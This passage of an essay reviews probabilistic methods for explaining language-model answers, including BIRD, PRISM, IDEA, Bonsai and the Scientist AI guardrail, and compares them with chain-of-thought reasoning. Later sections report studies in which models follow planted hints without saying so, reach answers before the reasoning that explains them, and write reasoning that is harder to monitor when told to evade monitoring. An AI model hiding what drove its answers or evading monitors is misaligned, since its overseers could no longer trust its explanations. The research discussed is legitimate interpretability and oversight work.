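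The conjunction rule is the best-known example in the literature on human error, but checking it takes only one comparison. A layer depends on the model updating consistently over several levels of evidence, which is harder. If the model gives an outcome a lower probability when the evidence for it gets stronger, some components of the mixture contain the wrong numbers, and those errors carry into the layer's prediction.

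Cho and Koshiyama also asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. On 60 scenarios without stated statistics, the average total of the two answers ranged from 92 to 117 across models, instead of 100. When the scenario stated the relevant rate, the discrepancy was zero. They call a total above 100 optimism and a total below 100 pessimism. These labels are doubtful because swapping the answers for success and failure would not change the total. The discrepancy is still solid evidence that the weight of a latent variable can depend on whether the script prompts for the probability of a statement or of its opposite.

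### Two kinds of probability, and which of them users can get

Potash, Cho and Koshiyama, and Zhu and Griffiths used probabilities that the models wrote out as numbers, while ThinkSum used token probabilities. A model can pass the test with one kind of probability and fail it with the other, because training on human feedback affects the two kinds differently.

In its original training, a model scores best when the probability it gives each token matches how often that token comes next in similar text. Feedback training then raises the probability of responses that people, or a program that imitates their preferences, rate highly. It does not reward the model for keeping a probability of 0.3 on an answer that is right 30% of the time. If another answer gets better ratings, its token probability can rise towards 1, yet the trained model may still write "70%" when asked how likely that answer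 is to be correct. This would fit the poor sampling that Jang and colleagues found in assistant models.

Additional training also changes the probabilities a model writes. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven raw models with their assistant versions on the success and failure questions. After the additional training, the two probabilities added up to 15 to 41 points more in all four Llama pairs and 6 to 16 points less in all five Qwen pairs. The training included more than human feedback, so the comparison doesn't show which part caused the changes. It does rule out that stated probabilities are a neutral reading of something the training left unchanged.

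Users of closed models usually have to rely on the numbers a model writes, since most leading providers now return few token probabilities or none. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, used written numbers for eight reasoning models for this reason. They add that token probabilities would be a poor guide even if they were available. A reasoning model's answer depends on the long text it writes first, so the probability of an answer straight after the question may differ greatly from how often the model ends up giving it.

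Researchers asked each model 30 times per item how likely one everyday event was given another, such as worse traffic than usual given an accident on the highway. The models rarely gave numbers in the middle of the scale. Their answers matched people's best for very likely and very unlikely events and worst for events in between, where people's own ratings varied most. A mixture built from such numbers would tend to have components near 0 or 1 and suggest more certainty than the evidence justifies.

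When both kinds of probability are available, a script should take its weights and components from the same kind, because the law of total probability gives no reason to expect weights of one kind to be consistent with components of the other.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

The direct answer that someone wants explained is often a choice, such as whether to send a patient for further tests. A layer might present that choice as the result of a probability and a comparison of each option's downsides. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' choices follow from the probabilities the models report.

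Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 7 and a missed case has a loss of 3, so acting is worthwhile only if the probability of a case is above 0.7. A model reports a probability of 0.6 but, in a separate call, decides to act. If the true probability is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 from acting and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from not acting, so the decision is right. An explanation that derived the decision from the reported 0.6 would wrongly imply that the model chose not to act.

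Sun and colleagues similarly split the loss from bad decisions into two parts. The first is the loss from following the reported probability instead of the true one. The second is the difference in loss between the choice that the reported probability implies and the choice that the model makes. This second part can be negative, and in the example it cancels the first.

The balance between the two kinds of error depended on the model, the difficulty of the task and the amount of reasoning. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5.5 made no errors of either kind on the simplest tasks. Without reasoning, its choices often didn't match the probabilities it reported. When Sun and colleagues put the probability into the prompt, GPT-5.5 with reasoning reliably made the choice that the probability implied. They suggest that its remaining mismatches on harder tasks come mainly from choices that aren't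 based on the probability it reports when asked separately.

They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on one skill at a time. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities much more than the decisions. When good decisions were rewarded instead, the decisions improved but the reported probabilities hardly changed, so the model had apparently learned to choose well without using the probability it would report. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

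A simple remedy in a pipeline is to have the script take the probability from the model and compare the costs itself. The decision then follows from the recorded number, but it may differ from the one the model would have made. This again makes the pipeline's answer explainable without making the model's direct answer any easier to explain.

### Scientist AI

Some proposals for safer AI depend on probability judgments that are consistent with one another. Potash lists several that rely on well-calibrated predictions instead of systems that pursue goals, including work on "oracle" AI, which only answers questions. The proposal that depends most on this consistency is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has no goals of its own and estimates how probable statements are. It could serve as a guardrail on AI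 agents that would block an action if the estimated probability of harm was above a threshold.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version. A neural network called the Predictor can answer a question directly. Alternatively, a second component, the Explainer, proposes statements relevant to the question, the Predictor estimates their probabilities, and the system averages over the results. This is a mixture with sentences as latent variables. Bengio and colleagues expect the direct answers to be less coherent than the averaged ones, and introduce the averaging partly to improve the direct answers.

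They argue that the explicit route is easier to trust because training penalizes misleading explanations. The training objective reaches its minimum only when all the Predictor's probabilities match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed starting point and the training data. Posterior probabilities obey the law of total probability, so any inconsistency among the Predictor's probabilities counts as an error.

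For example, suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.6 to the statement that an agent is copying itself to an outside server, and a probability of 0.5 to serious harm if it is. The probability of harm must then be at least 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the Predictor reports 0.01, training penalises the mismatch. The Predictor could understate the danger without this penalty only if it also got the intermediate statements wrong, and a person could check those.

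If training succeeded completely, the direct answer would equal the average over a full set of explanations, and the gap that Potash measured would disappear. This would answer the objection that a layer's record can lead to a different answer from the model's own. It would not prove that the network uses the listed statements to reach its direct answers, because a coherent predictor satisfies the law for every set of statements. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the network may contain information it can't express in words, which would never appear in an explanation.

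Coherent probabilities can also be inaccurate. A Predictor that gave both the copying statement and harm a probability of 0.01 could be consistent and still badly wrong. Bengio and colleagues rely on the training data to prevent this, and their accuracy results hold in the limit of large amounts of data and computation.

In Potash's measurements, two models with no training of this kind already come within about two percentage points of coherence on average, so near-agreement between the two routes seems realistic. Other models have persistent gaps, and averaging over more samples of their judgments would not remove these errors. Neither result applies directly to the Predictor, which its designers do not intend to build from an existing language model.

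The test also leaves out the small probabilities that matter most to a guardrail against catastrophes, because Potash chose items whose true probabilities were between 0.1 and 0.9. If Haiku's average gap of 0.37 in log-odds also held for small probabilities, the estimated risk of harm could be 5% by one route and 7.1% by the other. A guardrail with a 6% threshold would then allow the action under the first estimate and block it under the second.

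Training may fix this, but there is no finished system to test. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting raw text into statements must achieve, but they don't give a complete algorithm for it. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic magazine article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models.

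## Layers built from named factors

Scientist AI would average over statements that a person can read and judge. Three existing systems, BIRD, PRISM and IDEA, already build their answers from factors written in plain language, such as whether a loan applicant has stable employment. Such a factor is closer to a reason than "rabbit hut" was, because a reader can compare it with the facts of the case and argue about whether it should matter.

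### Where the factors come from

*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou et al., 2024) divides a question into a general scenario, two possible outcomes and the details of a particular case. In one example, the scenario is that someone wants to move around while charging a phone, and the outcomes are that a one-foot cord or a six-foot cord allows more freedom. The details might be that the person is carrying the charger.

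The model first writes ten sentences for each outcome, describing situations that would favour it. It then condenses these into factors with alternative values, such as "the charger is portable" and "the charger is unmovable". It labels each value with the outcome it supports, and the program drops any factor that makes no difference. Starting from situations was about four percentage points more accurate than asking for a list of factors directly.

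BIRD's prompt for generating factors leaves out the details of the case. As with ThinkSum's example words, this prevents the model from tailoring the list of factors to an answer it already favours. But the list may not fit the case, and if BIRD can't match any detail to a factor, it answers "unknown".

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts in a similar way but then has the model compare its factors with the case and add new ones for any detail they don't cover. This should produce a more complete list, but it also lets the model choose factors after it has seen the case.

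*Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (Nan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM. When the data are in a table, PRISM's factors are the columns, such as age and blood pressure. When the source is a text, the model writes a summary under each of several headings, and each summary becomes a factor. A factor called "storage" may therefore be a whole paragraph on the apple market, including the model's own prediction of the effect of high stocks on prices.

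### Three ways to calculate the answer

BIRD gives each factor value its own probability p_j for an outcome. If the case settles all the factors, it combines them as follows:

P(outcome | f₁, …, f_N) = Π p_j / [ Π p_j + Π (1 − p_j) ]

Suppose the outcome is that a lender should approve a loan. With invented values, stable employment has a p_j of 0.8, an acceptable level of debt 0.7 and a poor credit history 0.3. The product of the p_j values is 0.168 and the product of the 1 − p_j values is 0.042, so the probability is 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.042) = 0.80. Stable employment multiplies the odds by 4, acceptable debt by 2.33 and the poor credit history by 0.43.

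To find the p_j, the program draws 128 random combinations of factor values. The model rates the outcome for each combination on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The program converts these phrases to numbers between 0% and 100%, then adjusts the p_j so that the formula matches the ratings as closely as possible.

For a new case, the model infers the factor values from the details. The program averages over the possible values of any factor the case doesn't specify, weighting them equally. If the applicant's credit history were unknown, and a good one had a p_j of 0.7, the answer would be the average of 0.80 and 0.96, or 0.88.

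PRISM works in the opposite direction. It starts from a case and measures how much each factor moves the model's estimate. A single prompt contains two descriptions of a patient, for example, one of which has an extra detail such as "age 79", and the model estimates the probability of a stroke for both. The difference in log-odds is the contribution of age, given the other details in the description. PRISM averages this difference over K random sets S of other details, which approximates the Shapley value:

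φ_i = (1/K) × Σ [ logit p(S and i) − logit p(S) ]

It then adds the contributions to a base rate φ₀ and converts the total back into a probability:

p = σ(φ₀ + Σ φ_i)

Here logit converts a probability to log-odds, and σ does the reverse.

For an ordinary statistical model, exact Shapley values add up to the model's original output, but the probabilities a language model states don't add up in this way. They vary from call to call, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that they are inconsistent when models answer without reasoning. Nan and colleagues therefore treat the sum of PRISM's contributions as a new estimate. They argue that it should be better than the model's direct answer because models compare two cases more reliably than they judge one. The contributions explain this new estimate rather than the direct answer.

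IDEA uses logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes:

P(yes) = σ(α + Σ β_j f_j + Σ γ_ij f_i f_j)

Each f_j is 1 if the factor is favourable and 0 otherwise. A favourable factor adds its weight β_j to the log-odds, and two favourable factors together add a further γ_ij. In He and colleagues' credit example, stable employment has a weight of 1.82, an acceptable debt ratio 1.67 and a positive credit history 1.43. The first two together add another 0.62. With an invented α of −3, an applicant with stable employment, an acceptable debt ratio and a poor credit history has log-odds of −3 + 1.82 + 1.67 + 0.62 = 1.11, or a probability of 75%. A positive credit history would raise the probability to 93%.

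Like BIRD, IDEA fits its weights to the model's ratings of hypothetical combinations, but it also estimates the number that each phrase in those ratings stands for. It does this by expectation-maximisation, which ThinkSum also uses for its latent class model. Suppose "likely" currently stands for 0.85, and the regression predicts 0.75 for a combination that the model rated "likely". The first step assigns that combination a value in between, about 0.80. The second step refits the weights to these values and updates the number for each phrase.

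He et al. describe the resulting probabilities as calibrated. But the fitting uses no real outcomes, so it can only make the phrases consistent with the regression, not ensure that 80% of the loans with a probability of 0.80 turn out well.

### How accurate the answers are

Feng and colleagues tested BIRD on 350 pairs of cases in which both cases supported the same outcome. BIRD gave each case a probability separately, and the researchers checked whether the two probabilities matched human judgments of which case was stronger, or whether the two were equal. BIRD classified 59% of the pairs correctly, and GPT-4 with chain of thought classified 29% correctly. The researchers reported these results as F1 scores, which equal accuracy under the averaging they used.

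The gap is measured against a weak baseline. A system that always chose the first case would have scored 0.44, because people judged that case stronger in 44% of the pairs. GPT-4 scored lower, probably because it often gave both cases the same round number, which Nan and colleagues also observed in the newer GPT-4.1-mini. When GPT-4 could see both cases side by side, it scored 0.54. BIRD seems to do better in this test mainly because it makes finer distinctions.

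Much cruder numbers gave most of the same benefit. BIRD scored 0.57 with every p_j fixed at 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and using only the share of factors in favour of an outcome scored 0.53. Fitting the p_j mattered more for choosing the right outcome, where it raised accuracy by about six to nine points with Llama-3.1.

All these tests left out cases where BIRD answered "unknown". With Llama-3.1, these cases made up 19% to 34% of each of the three datasets used to measure accuracy. On the remaining cases, BIRD beat chain of thought by 1.5 to 1.7 points. With the older Llama-2, it lost to chain of thought on two of the three datasets. Feng and colleagues note that a user can fall back on chain of thought for the unknown cases, but those answers would not include any factors.

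He and colleagues compared several methods on five datasets, including stock movements, credit decisions and common-sense questions:

| Model and method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B, chain of thought | 67.7% |
| Qwen-3-32B, IDEA without interactions | 71.0% |
| Qwen-3-32B, BIRD | 71.4% |
| Qwen-3-32B, asked for a probability | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.2, chain of thought | 77.9% |
| Qwen-3-32B, IDEA | 78.6% |

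In this comparison, BIRD did worse than simply asking the model, both with the largest model and with two smaller Qwen models. IDEA gained 5.4 points over asking with the largest model, but only 0.2 and 1.5 points with the smaller ones. It beat GPT-5.2, which is now well behind the best models, by 0.7 points. On the credit data, IDEA was right 68.9% of the time. Approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time, since 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks.

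The table also shows that the most readable version of IDEA, which has no interactions, was less accurate than asking the model directly. In that version, each factor has a single weight that means the same in every case. The full version with seven factors has up to 21 interactions, although the fitting procedure sets many of them to zero. A reader who looks only at the main weights misses these interactions, without which the layer has no accuracy advantage. Using a regression seems to sacrifice little accuracy, since replacing it with a small neural network raised accuracy by only 0.7 points on average, a difference that was not statistically significant.

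Nan and colleagues tested PRISM with two models on four datasets, using AUC to measure how well it ranked cases, as in the concept bottleneck experiments. PRISM had the highest AUC in six of the eight comparisons, but five of those six leads were smaller than the standard error of PRISM's AUC. With both models, averaging five direct answers gave a slightly higher AUC than PRISM at predicting from doctors' notes which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

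These gains require a lot of computation. With six factors, IDEA needs about 84 calls to set up a scenario and 56 for each case. PRISM took about 93 seconds per patient on the stroke data and five and a half minutes per apple variety.

### Reading PRISM's contributions

One patient in the stroke data is an 82-year-old woman who smokes and has hypertension and heart disease. PRISM compares her with a reference person, a 40-year-old man with none of these risks. Hypertension adds 1.64 to the log-odds, age 1.17, smoking 0.85 and heart disease 0.66, while being female subtracts 0.08. Adding the total of 4.24 to a base of −4.60, which is a probability of 1%, gives −0.36. That is a 41% probability of stroke, and the woman did have one.

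This clearly explains why she ranks above other patients, but the 41% figure is much less secure because it depends on a base rate that comes from elsewhere. When the researchers prompted the model for the reference person's risk, its estimates averaged 0.1%. With that base rate, the same contributions give 6.5%. The accuracy tests can't show which base rate is better, because changing it raises or lowers every patient's estimated risk together and leaves the ranking unchanged.

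Individual contributions can also mislead. A glucose level of 117 adds 0.98 to the log-odds for a 29-year-old woman, but a level of 224 adds only 0.62 for a 68-year-old man. The effect of glucose may well depend on the rest of the case, but rounding is another likely cause. The prompt asks for risk scores from 1 to 10. If these stand for 10%, 20% and so on, moving from 1 to 2 adds 0.81 to the log-odds, while moving from 4 to 5 adds only 0.41. The smallest possible change in score therefore looks like a large effect in a low-risk patient, and a doctor might mistake the 0.98 for a medical judgment about glucose.

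The contributions are harder to check when the factors are paragraphs. Nan and colleagues used an industry report from 2024 to estimate whether the prices of different apples would rise in 2025:

| Factor | Honeycrisp | Granny Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1.76 | −0.74 |
| Demand | −0.55 | −0.25 |
| Storage | −1.09 | −0.66 |
| Imports and exports | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Government policy | 0.18 | 0.53 |
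| Costs | 0.26 | −0.37 |
| Competition from other varieties | −0.51 | −0.42 |
| Total | 0.05 | −2.27 |
| Probability of a price rise | 51% | 9% |

Honeycrisp prices later rose more than those of any other variety in the test, and Granny Smith prices fell the most. The largest contribution also makes sense, because the report forecast that Honeycrisp production would fall by about 17%, and scarcity tends to raise prices.

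The costs are harder to explain, because they count in favour of a price rise for Honeycrisp and against one for Granny Smith. Both summaries report that labour makes up about 60% of production costs and that fertiliser has become 92% more expensive over a decade. Perhaps the model treated high costs as pressure to charge more in one case and as a sign of a weak market in the other. The table shows whether costs counted for or against a price rise, but not why the model counted them that way.

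Nan and colleagues judge these accounts reasonable and easy to interpret, but they did not test whether any user understood the contributions, noticed an error in them or made a better decision using them.

### Factors that are missing

BIRD and IDEA both assume that their factors are complete. Once the factor values are known, nothing else about the case should affect the outcome:

P(outcome | factors, case) = P(outcome | factors)

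Without this assumption, the layer can average over the factors correctly and still leave out something decisive. Feng and colleagues examined cases that Llama-2 got wrong with BIRD but right with chain of thought. In 56.7% of them, the factors did not cover everything relevant in the case. In another 30%, the model had matched a detail to the wrong factor value.

He et al. had three credit analysts list factors for loan decisions without seeing the model's list. The analysts named nine and the model seven, with six in common. The reported overlap of 85.7% is the share of the model's factors that the analysts also named. The share of the analysts' factors that the model named, six of nine or 67%, is a better measure of how complete its list is. The model missed the applicant's existing relationship with the bank, the regional economy and the quality of any guarantor. Adding these raised accuracy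 by 2.3 points, so the omissions had a limited effect on average.

Factors missing from the list can still be decisive in a single case. In one stock prediction, all four of IDEA's factors were favourable and the probability of a rise was 81%, but the price fell. He et al. attribute the fall to warning signs in the options market, which no factor covered. The model's check of its own list had found no missing factors because the model had no access to options data.

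PRISM left out home advantage when it estimated the chance that Manchester City would beat Tottenham at home. Asked directly, the model gave City a 65% chance and began its explanation with home advantage. PRISM gave 44%, based on squad quality (+0.47), past meetings (−0.41), recent form (+0.15), injuries (−0.45) and external conditions (0). Each of PRISM's prompts mentions that City are at home, so any benefit is present in both of the estimates that the program subtracts to calculate a contribution, and it cancels out. Home advantage could only have entered through the base, but the five contributions give 44% only with a base of 50%, which gives City no advantage. City lost, which Nan and colleagues count in PRISM's favour, but one match can't show that leaving out home advantage was right.

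In these examples, readers can at least see the gap in the list of factors. He et al. give an example where seeing the list did not help. The question is whether someone who graduated from college in 2019 could have competed in the 2015 Olympics, but no Olympics were held that year. IDEA's factors are that the timeline permits participation (weight 2.31), that the person was the right age to compete (1.89) and that the educational timeline is consistent (0.72). Its answer is "yes", with a probability of 73%. He et al. call this correct because the graduate could plausibly have been between 18 and 22 at the time.

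There were no Olympic Games in 2015, but the scenario and the factors the model derived from it assume there were. If "timeline permits participation" covers this point, as one could argue, then its value is wrong. A reader who wonders whether the Games took place can see that no factor explicitly addresses this, while other readers will find three sensible considerations supporting a wrong answer. The researchers included the example in a discussion of interpretability without noticing the error.

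An explicit list is more useful for finding gaps in the case. If the case description has no information about a listed factor, a program can turn that factor into a question for the user, but it can't do this for factors missing from the list. Feng and colleagues used BIRD to select the most important unresolved factor in each of 250 cases, and asked crowd workers to compare its question with one the model wrote directly. The workers preferred BIRD's question 52.8% of the time and the model's 32.8%, and rated the two equal in the rest. This is good evidence that the factors help identify missing facts, though it doesn't show that people understand BIRD's probabilities.

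### Factors that overlap

BIRD also assumes that the factors are independent, so its formula treats each one as a separate piece of evidence. If the list includes both "stable employment" and "steady income", each with a p_j of 0.8, the formula gives 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94. But if the two factors describe the same fact, BIRD has counted it twice, and the right answer is 0.80.

Fitting to the model's ratings can correct this. If the model rates an applicant with a stable job and a steady income at 0.80, the p_j will settle at about 0.67 each, which the formula combines to 0.80. But when a case doesn't mention a factor, BIRD gives that factor's two values equal weight. If the case mentions only the stable job, and an unsteady income has a p_j of 0.33, the result is the average of 0.80 and 0.50, or 0.65. That is too low, because people with stable jobs usually have steady incomes.

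IDEA avoids equal weights by having the language model fill in the open factors 50 times, based on what the case mentions. If the model filled in a steady income 45 times out of 50, the estimate in the example would be 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.77. This is a better estimate, but it depends partly on the model's guesses about the applicant.

*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a short list of factors leaves many cases unmatched, while a long one contains more factors that depend on each other. Its system generates a long list, sorts it into themes and has the model propose hidden variables behind groups of related factors. For example, "financial stability" might explain why stable employment and steady income go together. The system then averages the result with the result of a simpler calculation that assumes the factors are independent.

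Qiu and colleagues report far fewer "unknown" answers than with earlier methods. This is an improvement only if the additional matches are correct, since a wrong match produces an explanation where BIRD would have returned "unknown". Their method also gives the reader more to follow: a longer list, a set of hidden variables and two models instead of one.

### Changing the weights

If a lender decides that credit history should not count, IDEA can set that factor's weight to zero and remove its interactions. The lender can also specify, for example, that one factor should matter twice as much as another. IDEA measures a factor's importance by how much the probability changes, on average, when the factor goes from unfavourable to favourable, which is 28 percentage points for stable employment in the credit example. IDEA then searches for weights that satisfy the lender's rule and change the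 importance of the other factors as little as possible.

He and colleagues compared this with telling the model to ignore a factor. They changed the factor's value, kept the others constant and measured how much of its effect remained. Telling Qwen-3-32B to ignore the factor reduced its effect by only 6% to 41%, depending on the prompting method, while IDEA reduced it by 100%.

The experiment showed that the written instructions were weak, which is worrying for anyone who relies on them. IDEA's 100% needed no experiment. It follows from the design, because a regression without a term for credit history can't respond to credit history.

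The guarantee also covers only the regression. A language model still reads the whole application when it decides the other factors, and again when it fills in the open ones. An applicant's unpaid debts could lead it to guess that employment is unstable, and credit history would then affect the answer through the employment factor. The experiment could not detect this because it kept the other factors constant. A more informative test would change the credit history in the application itself and check whether the final probability moves.

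There is some evidence that other factors can take the place of an excluded one. When He and colleagues removed one factor at a time from the credit model and refitted it, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on average, which they attribute to correlated factors compensating for the missing one. This compensation helps keep the model accurate, but it is a problem when a factor is removed to stop the model from using that information.

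Excluding a factor can also change the answer in an unintended way. In the earlier example, the applicant had a probability of 75% with a poor credit history and 93% with a good one. Setting the weight on credit history to zero gives 75% in both cases, so the lender now treats everyone as if their credit history were poor. Avoiding this requires raising α as well.

He et al. also asked three experts to rank the factors in 50 sets by importance without seeing IDEA's weights. The average rank correlation with IDEA's order was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. The weights are therefore plausible to experts, but this isn't evidence that they reflect how the language model reaches its own answers. The experts also ranked only the listed factors, so the result doesn't show whether the list left out any important ones.

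In a second test, the experts looked at 100 cases that IDEA got wrong. They removed factors they considered irrelevant and added ones they thought were missing. These edits corrected 38 cases. Equivalent feedback in words, given to the same model using chain of thought, corrected 12.

This is the most direct evidence from any of the three systems that people can do something useful with named factors, but the choice of cases makes it hard to say how useful. All 100 were errors, and with only two possible answers, any edit that changed the answer also corrected it. The same edits might have made some of IDEA's correct answers wrong, and the researchers did not report testing this. If the experts knew that the answers were wrong, they also knew which answer to aim for. The comparison with chain of thought is also uneven, because the cases were sampled from IDEA's mistakes and chain of thought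 may have had some of them right from the start. A fairer test would give experts a mix of right and wrong answers without telling them which were which, and count both the errors they fixed and the errors they introduced.

Some of IDEA's errors should be easy for a reader to find and correct by comparing the recorded factors with the text. In one case, an executive dismissed a proposal without reviewing the data, but the smallest Qwen model recorded that the decision-maker had evaluated it thoroughly. Mistakes in filling in factors accounted for 58% of the errors with this model and 32% with the largest. With the largest model, the regression itself caused the biggest share of errors, and a reader can't check its weights against the text. As models improve, the errors that remain may be the ones that a readable list of factors does least to expose.

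### A tree of claims

A layer can also arrange its parts in a hierarchy. Sanders and Van Durme (2026), in *Bonsai*, have a language model split a claim into smaller ones until each is simple enough to check against a document or video. "The hurricane affected Barbuda, Cuba, and Haiti" becomes three claims, one for each place. For each simple claim, the system retrieves several pieces of evidence, and the model adjusts a probability as it considers them in turn. If a claim H consists of two parts, A and B, then

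P(H) = P(A | B) × P(B)

The same rule applies at every level of the tree. Unlike BIRD, it doesn't require the parts to be independent, because the model evaluates A assuming that B is true.

The written record makes weak steps easier to find. One claim about a news video is that the Webb telescope's main camera will capture its first photons. A description of the deployed telescope raises the model's probability for this claim from 30% to 70%, and the telescope's name on the rocket raises it to 80%. Both suggest that the video is about Webb, but neither is about photons or a camera, so a reader can see that 80% is too high for this evidence.

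When the system has to choose between answers, multiplication penalizes the more detailed ones, because each simple claim lowers the product. Sanders and Van Durme therefore sometimes average the claims' probabilities instead. They also gave GPT-4o all the claims and their probabilities and had it choose the answer, which raised accuracy from 87.7% to 95.6% on school science questions and from 65.5% to 68.8% on questions about television episodes.

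Sanders and Van Durme acknowledge in their description of the method that using GPT-4o as the judge makes Bonsai less transparent, although their results table marks both versions as transparent. With that judge, the answer no longer follows from the recorded probabilities by a formula, so the first premise fails. The tree then has the same role as a chain of thought. Sanders and Van Durme compared Bonsai's probabilities with people's, but did not test whether people could use the trees to find or correct a mistake.

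## Compared with reasoning the model writes itself

The fourth premise is that a single completion doesn't explain its answer as well as a layer's record does. This was easy to accept in 2022, when GPT-2 XL's direct answer to the binne bam question was one word. Current models usually write out their reasoning first, so a layer's record should be compared with an answer that includes its chain of thought.

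### What written reasoning has in its favour

A chain of thought is in ordinary language, and nobody has to choose its variables in advance, so any of the model's knowledge can come up. When Nan and colleagues asked a model directly about Manchester City's chances, its explanation began with home advantage, which PRISM had left out. Written reasoning can also show how a factor affects the answer, for example that growers may pass rising labour costs on to shops, while PRISM's table has only a number for costs.

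On hard tasks, writing out its reasoning can also improve a model's answer. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses and then must name the biased button. A player can lose by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss in success rate from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, and the loss from poor button choices by 3.0.

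This shows that writing helps, but the content of the text may not be the reason. The model might benefit from the extra computation, or its choice of words might carry information that a reader would miss, which would be a form of leakage. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested both possibilities on a model with 175 billion parameters. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning gave no gain in accuracy, and a reworded version of the reasoning worked about as well as the original. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, ordinary reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. The content of the text seems to have mattered, at least for this model.

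### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Even useful reasoning can omit what decided the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which the prompt contained multiple-choice questions with the options reordered so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for a new question. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern, and when B was wrong, the models still argued for it in detail.

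Later studies put a hint into the question and check whether a model that follows the hint admits it. Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and found that for some types of hint the models acknowledged it as little as 25% of the time. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, ran a larger test on 12 open models. It combined 498 exam questions with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 responses, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched these responses for words related to the hint, and found them

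- only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases
- in both the reasoning and the final answer text in 32.4%
- in neither in 11.8%
- only in the answer text in 0.5%.

Someone who read the full reasoning would therefore have found a trace of the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with about 33% for someone who read only the answer text. GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. This matters for users of the leading closed models, who see only a summary of the reasoning.

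The percentages are rough. The search words include "source" and "pattern", which a model may use for other reasons, so 88% could be too high. But some of the 11.8% may be ordinary mistakes with no influence to report, because a model that was going to get the question wrong anyway would sometimes choose the hinted option by chance. According to Young, changing only the method of detecting acknowledgments can change the measured rate by up to 30 points. The rise from 25% to 88% is therefore not good evidence that models have become more open.

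Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. When they replaced these chains with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one, so the chains in those cases did affect the answer.

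The distinction is sound, but it is of limited help to a reader who wants to know why the model answered C. If the model would have answered A without the professor's opinion, an explanation that omits that opinion leaves out the reason the reader was looking for. BIRD and IDEA have the same problem when their lists omit a decisive factor.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Researchers can also test whether an answer depends on the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA.

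Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied this test to newer reasoning models, all fairly small. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after its last change. But the rate varied widely by task. The answer changed in 2% of cases where the model had to choose a software tool, 41% of multiple-choice questions, and 81% of maths problems with a numeric answer, so the title is misleading for maths.

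The text after the last change may still be useful, because a model may use those 760 tokens to check its result. If the check succeeds, the answer stays the same, and the test counts the whole check as text written after the decision, even though a failed check might have changed the answer.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar difference between tasks in two larger models. They trained a small network to predict the final answer from the model's activations partway through the reasoning, and had another language model try to predict it from the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the network could predict the answer long before the language model could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two predictions of DeepSeek-R1's answers improved at nearly the same rate, with an average difference of 0.012, compared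 with 0.417 on MMLU-Redux. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, where the difference was 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.435 on MMLU-Redux.

How hard a task is depends on the model, so a better model may not need the written reasoning that a current model needs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's when the models are told to evade monitoring. One reason it gives is that Astra needs to write down less to reach a solution. On complex tasks, Astra still seems to have difficulty hiding the reasoning it depends on.

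The binne bam question is easy enough that a current model could probably answer it without writing anything first, so its written reasoning about furry animals and small dwellings might have no effect on the answer. But the formula for a mixture uses the recorded probabilities no matter how easy the question is.

### Voting over many chains

Self-consistency, which takes a vote over many chains of thought, is already a mixture. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, treat the reasoning as a latent variable. Instead of summing over all possible chains, the method samples m of them and counts the answers:

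vote share of a = (number of chains that end in a) / m

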